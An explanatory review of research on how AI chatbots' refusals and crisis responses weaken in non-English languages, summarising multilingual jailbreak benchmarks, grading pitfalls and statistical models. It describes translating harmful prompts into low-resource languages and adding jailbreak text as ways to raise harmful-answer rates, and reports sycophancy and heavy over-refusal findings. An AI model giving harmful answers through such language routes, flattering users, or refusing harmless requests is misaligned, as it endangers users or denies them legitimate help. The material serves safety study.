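# Weaker Safety Behaviour of AI Chatbots in Non-English Conversations on Sensitive Topics

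## Safety behaviour and how a language gap is measured

Developers train the large language models behind AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline requests for help with serious harm, and to respond with care when someone writes about suicide or self-harm. Much of that training and most of the testing have been in English. Since 2023, researchers have put the same dangerous requests to chatbots in English and in other languages, and have often found that harmful answers are more common in the other languages. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the language and how harmful answers are counted, and a few models do worse in English.

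The way replies are counted affects what a safety score means. A chatbot can score well in Yoruba because it recognises harmful requests, or because it can barely read the language and replies with nonsense.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The model learns its languages at this stage, and it generally handles a language better when the training text contains more of it. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any text, including a harmful request.

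Safety tuning comes afterwards. In the supervised part, the developer collects prompts, writes or selects a good answer to each, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. In the preference part, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers the way those people would. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula. The reward model's training penalty for each pair is −log σ(p − r), where p is the preferred answer's score, r is the rejected answer's score, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.05 if the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, and about 3 if it scores 3 points lower. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a second penalty that keeps it from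 drifting too far from its supervised version.

An AI system can supply the preferences too. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) describes constitutional AI, a method in which a model drafts a harmful answer, criticises the draft against a list of principles that people wrote, and revises it. The draft and the revision then serve as a preference pair. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, combines human feedback with data it generates from its own ideas about how Claude should behave.

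These examples are usually in English, so a chatbot can be fluent in a language in which it was trained on few or no examples of refusals. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in roughly this way, with models learning languages in pretraining that safety tuning then fails to cover. The research is also mostly in English, which appears about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language, in the survey by Yong and colleagues.

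### Three layers of protection

The model's own answer is only the first safeguard against harm to the user. Many services add a guard model, a separate and usually smaller classifier that checks the user's message or the chatbot's answer. The product can also show a help message, whatever the model has written.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the first two layers for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to withhold self-harm instructions and steer the person towards help, and classifiers block answers that go against that training. OpenAI also trains the model to include helplines in its answers to people who express suicidal intent: the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international helpline directory elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had begun adapting these resources to local conditions in the US and Europe,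 with other markets to follow. Anthropic's Claude.ai has the third layer, a banner that does not depend on what the model writes. It appears when a classifier finds signs of suicidal thinking in a conversation, and it lists helplines from a network covering more than 170 countries. Under Anthropic's protocol, the banner also appears for fiction centred on suicide.

Each layer has its own language coverage. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) says that the developers of the guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard report coverage of 17 and 119 languages respectively, and that the multilingual data behind such tools is largely machine-translated English. A banner helps only if the classifier recognises distress in the user's language and the person who answers the phone speaks that language.

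This limits what most experiments can measure. Researchers who call a model through a programming interface, or run a downloaded copy, mostly see only the first layer. A gap they find could be wider or narrower in the app people use.

### Refusing, and responding to a crisis

Safe behaviour is fairly simple to define for a request such as instructions for a weapon. The model should decline, and ideally explain why or offer a harmless alternative. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines, and the unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Many papers call the unsafe-response rate the attack success rate or jailbreak rate, even when the prompt is a plain question.

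A high refusal rate isn't good in itself, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect one. Researchers therefore also test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) gave five models 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts that sounded harmful in each of the European Union's 24 official languages.

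To respond well to a person who writes that they want to die, a chatbot has to notice the danger, ask about it, withhold methods, and direct the person to help they can reach. A bare refusal can be a failure. Anthropic checks, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and whether it offers resources without being overbearing. A chatbot may do worse in one language than in another on any of these points. For example, a warm, fluent answer in Tamil that ends with an American phone number would pass most refusal tests but be of little use to someone in Chennai.

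### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers usually sort languages by how much text in each language a model could have learned from. They commonly measure this by the language's share of CommonCrawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Deng and colleagues count a language as high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

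Languages rank very differently by number of speakers. Czech is high-resource at 1.03% of the archive and has about 10 million native speakers in the EU, according to Kanepajs and colleagues. Bengali is low-resource, although it has 285 million native speakers according to Deng and colleagues. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Japanese with a larger share than Chinese (5.09% against 4.17%) but about a ninth as many speakers.

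This is because the archive counts pages, so people who write little online, or who publish in English because they went to school in it, add little or nothing to their own language's share. Common Crawl, which runs the archive, also acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. It labels pages with an automatic detector that can identify only 160 of the world's several thousand languages. A language's share is therefore a rough measure of how much of that language a model was trained on. The number of speakers is a better guide to how many people a weakness affects.

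*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that there is no agreed cut-off for calling a language low-resource. It divides a language's share of websites by its share of the world's native speakers, which gives 10.59 for English and 0.96 for Spanish, and sets its cut-off at 0.1. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, use an older scheme based on how much labelled and unlabelled data exists. In that scheme, Hindi is high-resource and Bengali is mid-resource, each one category higher than in Deng's list. Averages for "low-resource languages" in two papers can therefore cover different languages, so it is worth checking which ones are included.

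### The arithmetic of a gap

The language gap is the difference between a model's safety score in English and its score in another language on matched prompts, which are the same requests in both languages. Without matching, the gap could arise just because the prompts in one language were harder.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher sends a model 200 harmful prompts in English and the same 200 in another language. Ten of the English answers (5%) and 40 of the others (20%) are unsafe, a gap of 15 percentage points. This makes unsafe answers four times as common in the other language, but that ratio doesn't show how many answers are unsafe. It would be the same with 1 unsafe answer in English and 4 in the other language, though the gap would then be only 1.5 points. With 200 prompts per language, chance also makes the 15-point estimate uncertain, and a simple 95% interval runs from roughly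 9 to 21 points.

Now suppose a speaker of the language reads the 160 answers counted as safe and finds that 24 are incoherent. All the English answers made sense.

| What the researcher counts | English | Other language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, out of all prompts | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15 points |
| Unsafe answers, out of coherent answers | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 176 (22.7%) | 17.7 points |
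| Coherent and safe answers, out of all prompts | 190 of 200 (95%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 27 points |

Every row describes the same model. The first row is useful for judging how much harmful text the model produces. The second is closer to how it behaves when it gives a usable answer, and the third counts the prompts it handled properly. If a later version learned the language better and answered all 24 of those prompts harmfully, and nothing else changed, its unsafe-response rate would rise from 20% to 32%.

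Published studies differ in which answers they include when calculating the rate of harmful ones. Deng and colleagues divide by all answers and report "invalid" ones separately. Shen and colleagues divide by relevant answers only and report how often the model gave one. For GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, they found that 76% of answers in Hausa were relevant and that 32% of those were harmful, or about 24% of all answers. The 32% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the figures in Deng's paper.

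A model can have a low unsafe-response rate because many of its answers are incoherent. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the unsafe-response rate in the other language minus the rate in English, so a positive number means weaker safety. Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 13% of the study's prompts in English and 1% in Yoruba. By this measure it is 12 points safer in Yoruba, but native speakers judged that it had understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a lower rate in Yoruba, 6% against 13%, but it had understood 92% of the prompts, so its low rate is believable. Llama 2's chat model had a low rate in Bengali in Deng and colleagues' data, with 1.3% of answers unsafe, but this is as doubtful as Qwen3's result because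 41% of its answers were invalid.

But a negative gap can be real. Vicuna, a 2023 model without specific safety tuning, gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English prompts in that dataset and 15% of the Chinese ones, and hardly any of its Chinese answers were invalid.

Automatic filters catch only some incoherent answers. *Minionese* (2026) discards an answer if it is under 20 characters, contains too much garbled text, or is in neither English nor the language of the prompt, or if the language detector's confidence is too low. An answer that repeats the user's question word for word could pass all those checks, and Anyanwu's team saw Llama 3.1 8B do that in Yoruba. Some prompts also test ability more than safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) dropped its copyright questions because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba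 lyrics.

Errors in translation or grading can also create a gap or hide one. Kanepajs and colleagues found that 2 of the 19 harmful prompts GPT-4o answered in Latvian had become harmless in translation, one of them because "take advantage of" had turned into making use of people's strengths. Many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and these judges can be wrong. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, had people check 100 answers on which two such judges disagreed. People considered 88 of them safe, and GPT-4 had marked 70 of those as unsafe. For this reason *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report of a joint government test, uses the human grade when it differs from the LLM judge's.

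Averages over many languages can also mislead, because they can hide low scores in individual languages. Using harmlessness scores out of 100 for ten languages, Yong and colleagues showed that ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 to 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 to 70.1). Vicuna averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali, and only the Bengali score is relevant to a Bengali speaker.

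### What different kinds of evidence can show

Matched-prompt experiments are the most direct evidence of a gap. They measure how often a particular model fails on a fixed list of requests, which is very different from how often real users receive a harmful answer. Statistical re-analysis of the results can separate the effect of language from the effects of the model, the prompt and the translation, but any mistakes in the original grades carry over.

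Mental-health tests examine how chatbots respond to users in crisis, and refusal rates are a poor measure of those responses. Researchers often write the test messages themselves, and people in distress may write differently. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave unsafely. Native speakers can find failures that a translated list of prompts misses, but their success rate is a poor estimate of everyday risk because they are looking for failures.

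Audits of public chatbots test the finished product with all its layers, but they usually can't show which layer failed. Developers can see real conversations and unreleased models, which outsiders mostly can't, and they decide what to publish. Researchers have to retrain models or examine their internal activity to find out why a gap exists, and they generally do this on small open models that may differ from the big commercial ones. Trials of remedies can show that a particular change narrows the gap, but they also need to test for over-refusal, because a model could close the gap by refusing everything in every language.

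## Refusal tests with the same prompts in several languages

Three research teams published the first large tests of the same prompts in several languages in October 2023. All three found that chatbots gave harmful answers more often outside English, but the gap ranged from zero in Italian to more than 50 percentage points in Zulu.

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used English list, into twelve languages. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English and graded them by hand. In English, GPT-4 complied with 5 of the 520 requests, or about 1%. The rate was 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. It was under 15% in each of the other eight languages, including Italian, where it was 0.6%, slightly lower than in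 English.

The paper's headline figure, 79%, is the share of prompts that GPT-4 answered harmfully in at least one of the four weakest languages. This is a sensible measure of what an attacker could get by trying several languages, but it greatly overstates the risk for someone who writes only in Zulu.

The results also make GPT-4 look safer in Hmong and Guarani than it was. About two thirds of its answers in each language were unclear, often because it only named the language or translated the request into English. Among the clear answers, 86% were harmful in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. GPT-4 understood enough of these languages to give harmful answers, although its answers were less detailed than those a well-known English jailbreak produced.

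Deng and colleagues built the MultiJail dataset to test ChatGPT and GPT-4. It started with 315 English prompts covering 18 kinds of harm; 300 prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, for a total of 3,150 including the English originals, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. GPT-4 graded English translations of the answers. In a pilot, its grades agreed closely with human grades, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

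The two teams happened to test the same version of GPT-4, from June 2023, and six languages appear in both studies.

| Language | Harmful answers, AdvBench (520 prompts) | Harmful answers, MultiJail (315 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 12.7% |

The Bengali rates agree to within a point even though the prompts, translators and graders were all different, which is good evidence that GPT-4 really was weaker in Bengali. The Thai rates differ by a factor of two, so a single benchmark's figure for one language is best read as a rough estimate.

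MultiJail is the source of the common claim that low-resource languages are about three times as likely to yield harmful content. For ChatGPT, the average rate was 4.3% in the three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and 14.9% in the three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). For GPT-4, the averages were 3.6% and 10.2%. With only three languages in each group, one can dominate the average, as Bengali did for ChatGPT with a rate of 28%. Swahili and Javanese averaged 8.3%, below both Korean (9.8%) and Thai (18.1%), which Deng's team classes as medium-resource. Swahili had the same rate as Vietnamese, 7.9%.

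GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT in most of the languages, most visibly in Thai, where its rate was 5% compared with ChatGPT's 18%. In Javanese, GPT-4 did worse, at 11.4% compared with 8.6%, and another 13% of its answers were invalid.

Deng's team also tested machine-translated prompts, which raised ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers across the nine languages only from 10.2% to 11.2%, so poor translation doesn't explain the gap with English. Adding a widely shared jailbreak text, written to talk a model out of its rules, had a much larger effect. ChatGPT then gave harmful answers to 72% of the English prompts and 81% of the others, and GPT-4 to 28% and 41%, with little difference between high- and low-resource languages. In relative terms, the language gap was therefore larger for people who simply asked a question. Someone determined to misuse ChatGPT could add the jailbreak text and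 get harmful answers in English most of the time.

### A larger and broader test

The third 2023 dataset is XSafety, from *All Languages Matter*. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 kinds of safety problem. Most of the prompts come from a Chinese benchmark. Wang, Tu and colleagues removed the items specific to China, translated the rest with Google Translate, and had professional translators correct the results in two rounds. The first round changed 15.5% of the sentences, a rough indication of how often raw machine translation makes mistakes.

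| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, average of the other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | Bengali, 37.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | Japanese, 29.9% |
| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 23.6% | Hindi, 36.5% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | Bengali, 81.6% |

Llama 2 has no results for Arabic or Bengali. Every model did worse in each non-English language than in English, which isn't true in MultiJail or most of the later tests.

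Some of this gap is about ability. In the scenario where ChatGPT did worst, the model has to tell a dangerous everyday action from a safe one, and a wrong choice counts as unsafe even if the model just misunderstood the question. ChatGPT also graded most of the answers, including its own, from English translations. When people regraded a sample of ChatGPT's answers in eight of the languages, they agreed with the automatic grade on 95% of the English answers but only about 86% of the Russian and Hindi ones. The automatic grader had overstated the unsafe rate in six of the seven non-English languages in that sample. ChatGPT's gap in the sample was about 8 points by the automatic grades and about 6 by the human grades.

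Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 6% of the English prompts in XSafety and 57% of those in MultiJail. The choice of prompts can matter more than the language, and rates from two benchmarks can't be compared unless the models and prompts are known to be similar.

### How closely the gap follows the amount of text

The usual explanation, that models are less safe in languages with less text on the web, fits Zulu and Bengali reasonably well but Japanese badly. Japanese has a larger share of the web archive than Chinese, yet ChatGPT's unsafe rate in XSafety was 21% in Japanese and 8% in Chinese. Wang's team point instead to the makeup of the training data, using GPT-3's data as a stand-in because OpenAI hasn't published the makeup of ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT was safer in Chinese than in French, even though French made up 1.8% of GPT-3's data and Chinese only 0.1%.

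Kanepajs and colleagues tested the explanation statistically in 2024, on five large models and the 24 official EU languages. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classify the answers. For each model they then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the chance of a harmful answer to the language's share of the web archive:

P(harmful answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

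Here X is the logarithm of the language's share. A negative β₁ means that harmful answers become more common as the share gets smaller.

| Model | β₁ | Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | No (p = 0.66) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | No (p = 0.66) |
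| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | No (p = 0.66) |

These effects are fairly small. If X is a natural logarithm, as is usual, a language with a tenth as much text as another has about 1.4 times the odds of a harmful answer from GPT-4o, and about 1.5 times from Mistral Large 2. That would raise a 6% rate to between 8% and 9%. The increase is much smaller than the one Yong, Menghini and Bach found in Zulu, but EU languages are not as low-resource as Zulu. Based on the EU survey figures that Kanepajs and colleagues cite, only about 2 million people in the EU have one of its low-resource official languages as their first mother tongue.

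Claude and Gemini may also have a gap. Their slopes are two thirds the size of GPT-4o's, but they gave so few harmful answers in any language that 100 prompts per language were too few to tell whether the slopes were real. The significant results may be slightly less certain than they appear, because the regression treats 2,400 answers as independent although they come from the same 100 prompts and only 24 languages.

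The same team found no link between over-refusal and the amount of text for any of the five models. But judging by the fitted coefficients, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly nine in ten of the harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about seven in ten, in almost every language. So these models scored well on harmful prompts but were also very cautious in general.

### Small open models, in Somali and in European languages

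*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four open models, which anyone can download and run, in Somali, a language with 15 to 20 million native speakers. The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Dahir took 100 English prompts from AdvBench and a similar list, translated them into Somali, and sent both versions with the same English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted most of the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones.

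| Model | Refusals, English | Refusals, Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Somali | Unclear answers, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88 to 98) | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68 to 87) | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61 to 80) | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31 to 50) | 0% | 10% | 30% |

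The gaps in refusals between English and Somali are far too large to be due to chance. Llama, for example, refused 93 prompts in English that it did not refuse in Somali, and none the other way round. But when a model refused only in English, its Somali reply was mostly gibberish, off topic or in the wrong language. The rate of harmful answers was 12 points higher in Somali than in English for Llama, 10 points higher for Gemma, the same for Qwen and 13 points lower for Aya.

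Dahir then gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts to test how well they could use the language. Llama's answers were on topic 6% of the time, and Qwen's never were. Aya refused a third of the prompts. Gemma did far better than the rest but still poorly, with 62% of its answers on topic and 32% helpful.

Gemma's results are the clearest sign in the study of a real safety gap between English and Somali. Dahir found that 9 of Gemma's 10 harmful Somali answers were coherent, while none of the other models' 20 were. Gemma could write some Somali, gave no harmful answers in English, and gave harmful answers to about a tenth of the Somali prompts (with 100 prompts, the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 17%). This gap is much smaller than the headline numbers.

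Even this calls for caution, because Dahir translated the prompts, checked the judge, and was the only grader of the harmless prompts. Developers may also have trained their models on these well-known English lists, which would make the English refusal rates look better than they should.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test of open models in 12 European languages. Their test set, RefusEU, has 1,400 harmful prompts per language, 100 for each of 14 hazards. Two guard models graded the answers, and GPT-4o mini decided when they disagreed. These are the unsafe-response rates in four of the languages:

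| Model | English | German | Slovenian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 0.7% | 33.7% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3% | 0.4% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.7% | 2.8% | 23.4% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6% | 11.4% | 42.5% | 31.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

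The paper gives two slightly different sets of results for the Llama models. The table uses the set whose averages match its individual figures. In the other set, the smaller Llama's result in Slovenian is 29.5%.

Model size seems to matter a lot. The smaller Llama and Qwen models were far less safe than the larger ones in Slovenian and Latvian. In English the difference was only a few points, and the smaller Llama was the safer of the two. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was almost perfectly safe in English, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed its weakness in the other two languages.

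Mistral Nemo had a large safety problem in English too, and was safer in Latvian. The open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, was the safest in the group, but its refusals were nearly always in English, whatever the language of the question. Only 1% of its answers to German prompts were in German. This hardly matters for a bomb-making request, but someone asking about self-harm in Latvian may not be able to read the reply.

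### Prompts that only roughly match

RefusEU matches its prompts only loosely across languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues had language models write the prompts separately in each language, using the same hazards and writing styles, and kept only those that two guard models classified as unsafe. The English prompts could still be more extreme than the Slovenian ones, or the reverse. In an early trial, one of the models used to write them produced unsafe prompts 74% of the time in English and 21% in Slovenian. Small differences between languages, such as German looking safer than English, are therefore hard to interpret. A difference between 1% and 34% is less likely to come from the prompts alone, especially when a larger model from the same family does much better on the same prompts.

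*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four other languages spoken in Nigeria. Gemini refused about 90% of the English prompts, 55% of those in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, the English prompts are blunt requests, while the others put the same intent in a local story or historical setting. Faruna chose this design to reflect how people might really ask, but because the language and the framing change together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

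Another weakness is the grader, a program that looks for English phrases such as "I can't" and so could count a polite refusal in Igala as a harmful answer. The test also used only 14 prompts per language, so the order of the four languages could easily be chance. If Gemini refused 5 of the 14 prompts in Igala and 8 in Yoruba, the 95% intervals for its refusal rates are about 16% to 61% and 33% to 79%.

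Anyanwu's team tested the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, with native speakers as graders, and found fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both could be right. But Faruna's figures are best treated as a reason to run a proper test in these languages, particularly Igala, which other researchers have hardly studied.

### Agreeing with the user

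A chatbot can also be unsafe by agreeing with someone who is wrong or planning something harmful, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 38 languages, using six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each language had 4,950 prompts, 150 on each of 33 topics. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree.

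The models didn't write any answers. For each prompt x the researchers prepared one reply that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, and calculated how likely the model was to produce each of them. The score of a reply y made up of N tokens (words or word fragments) is

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

which is the average log-probability of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the agreeing reply scores higher, the prompt counts as sycophantic. The lowest group consists of five languages that are almost absent from the usual training data for following instructions: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

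| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models agreed more often in the last group than in the first. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, showed no penalty in the middle group, where most of the languages are Indian. This suggests that a developer can remove the gap for the languages it concentrates on, but that the benefit may not extend to other languages.

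Shah and colleagues also found that safety training gave no extra protection on the four most dangerous topics, such as illegal activities and substance use, though they had expected some. Mistral's rate rose by 29 points from the first group of languages to the last, both on these topics and on neutral ones such as diet and technology.

The method removes the need to grade garbled text, but a model may still not understand the prompt. A model that can't read Khmer should choose each reply about 50% of the time, and four of the six models are between 45% and 57% in the last column. Those rates look at least as much like guessing as like flattery. Guessing wouldn't explain why several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. In some of the published examples, however, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's words, and a model that doesn't understand the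 prompt may assign a higher probability to repeated words. Testing with nonsense prompts, or with replies that reuse the same number of the user's words, would help to show whether repetition explains the high rates.

### How the designs compare

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| Study | Prompts per language | Source of the non-English prompts | Models | Grading |
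|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* | 520 | Google Translate | GPT-4 | People |
| Deng and colleagues | 315 | Native speakers | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three small open models | GPT-4 |
| *All Languages Matter* | 2,800 | Google Translate, corrected by professionals | ChatGPT, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna | Mostly ChatGPT, with human checks |
| Kanepajs and colleagues | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | Google Translate | Five large models from 2024 | GPT-4o mini |
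| Dahir | 100 harmful, 50 harmless (Somali only) | The author, a native speaker | Four open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the author |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 1,400 | Language models, separately in each language | Seven open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Two guard models and GPT-4o mini |
| Faruna | 14 | The author, with local framing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A list of English phrases |
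| Shah and colleagues | 4,950 | Machine translation, reviewed by two volunteers per language | Six open models, 7 to 24 billion parameters | None, calculated from the model's probabilities |

Using more prompts makes a refusal rate more precise, but it doesn't correct for a biased grader or for prompts that don't match across languages. Dahir's 100 carefully paired prompts are more informative about Somali than several thousand would be without the control for language ability. A translated prompt may be a request that no speaker of the language would make. Locally written prompts avoid this problem, but they can't be compared exactly with English ones. Researchers have since re-analysed the MultiJail results to estimate how much of the variation comes from the language and how much from the prompt and the model.

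### Self-harm prompts

Most of these benchmarks include prompts about suicide or self-harm, but very few of the studies report separate results for them. Dahir's study does, with 10 such prompts in each language. Averaged over the four models, the refusal rate was 73 percentage points lower in Somali than in English. The gap in the other categories ranged from 53 points for misinformation to 80 for privacy, so self-harm was close to the average. With so few prompts, this is only a rough indication. Because most of the Somali answers were unclear, it mainly shows that the models failed to decline in a way a reader could understand, not how often they gave dangerous information.

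Deng and colleagues open their paper with a question about hiding self-injury from other people, to which ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese but unsafely in Thai and Swahili. They show rates by type of harm only in a colour chart, and single out the results for weapons in Bengali and substance abuse in Thai. XSafety has 200 prompts on mental health and 200 on physical harm, including self-harm, in every language, but it also shows results by category only in a chart. RefusEU has 100 prompts on suicide and self-harm per language but gives no separate rate for them. Shah and colleagues include mental health treatment among their four dangerous topics but report the four together.

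### Older models and weak languages

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral have since replaced all the commercial models in these studies. The 2023 rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are out of date, and so, to a lesser extent, are the 2024 results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results show that a gap existed and roughly where, but they can't be used as estimates for current chatbots.

The small open models are also old, but a downloaded copy doesn't change, so a weakness in Llama 3.1 8B can last as long as people keep running it. Dahir points out that developers build such models into local tools and cheap services for African and diaspora users.

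Bengali was the most consistently weak language. It had the highest rate of unsafe answers of the languages tested for ChatGPT and GPT-4 in MultiJail, and for ChatGPT and Vicuna in XSafety. GPT-4 was also weak in Bengali on AdvBench. Thai was a problem for ChatGPT and, on one of two benchmarks, for GPT-4. Hindi had a higher rate of unsafe answers than English wherever these studies measured refusals in it, generally by a wide margin but by only about 6 points for GPT-4. Among European languages, Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian had notably weak results in the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Somali and Igala each had poor results in the only one of these studies that tested refusals in that language. Swahili is harder to classify, because ChatGPT handled it about as well as Vietnamese.

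## Separating the effects of model, language, prompt and translation

A chatbot's rate of harmful answers in Bengali depends on how cautious the model is in general, how well it handles Bengali, which requests the researchers chose and how faithfully the translator rendered them. The rate alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which AI system is safer rest on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. Matched prompts don't fully solve this, because translation errors and the model's failure to understand some prompts still affect the rates.

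### A formula with a term for each cause

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes with item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are chatbots, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct.

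The team put the MultiJail prompts, in all ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, the developer of Grok. They ran most of the models at four settings of how randomly the model picks its words, which made 61 configurations. They collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all, and GPT-5.2 graded them. The formula for the chance of a safe answer is

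P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Term | What it stands for | Value in English |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general | Estimated |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this configuration is in this language | 0 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely | Estimated |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for all configurations | 0 |
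| τ | How much harder this particular prompt is in this language, beyond γ | 0 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Estimated |

For example, a hypothetical prompt with α = 1 and β = −2 would be fairly easy to refuse, and a configuration with θ = 0.9 is about average in the study.

| Case | Value inside σ | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 − (−2) = 2.9 | 95% |
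| Another language, with δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3 | 0.7 − (−1.7) = 2.4 | 92% |
| The same language, with τ = 1.5 on this prompt | 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9 | 71% |

The drop from 95% to 92% comes partly from the configuration and partly from the language. The much larger drop to 71% comes from this one prompt, so a developer should check the prompt's translation, or how the model handles that subject in that language, before retraining the model on the whole language. A larger α gives more weight to the differences between configurations and prompts. With α = 2, the three chances would be 99.7%, 99.2% and 86%.

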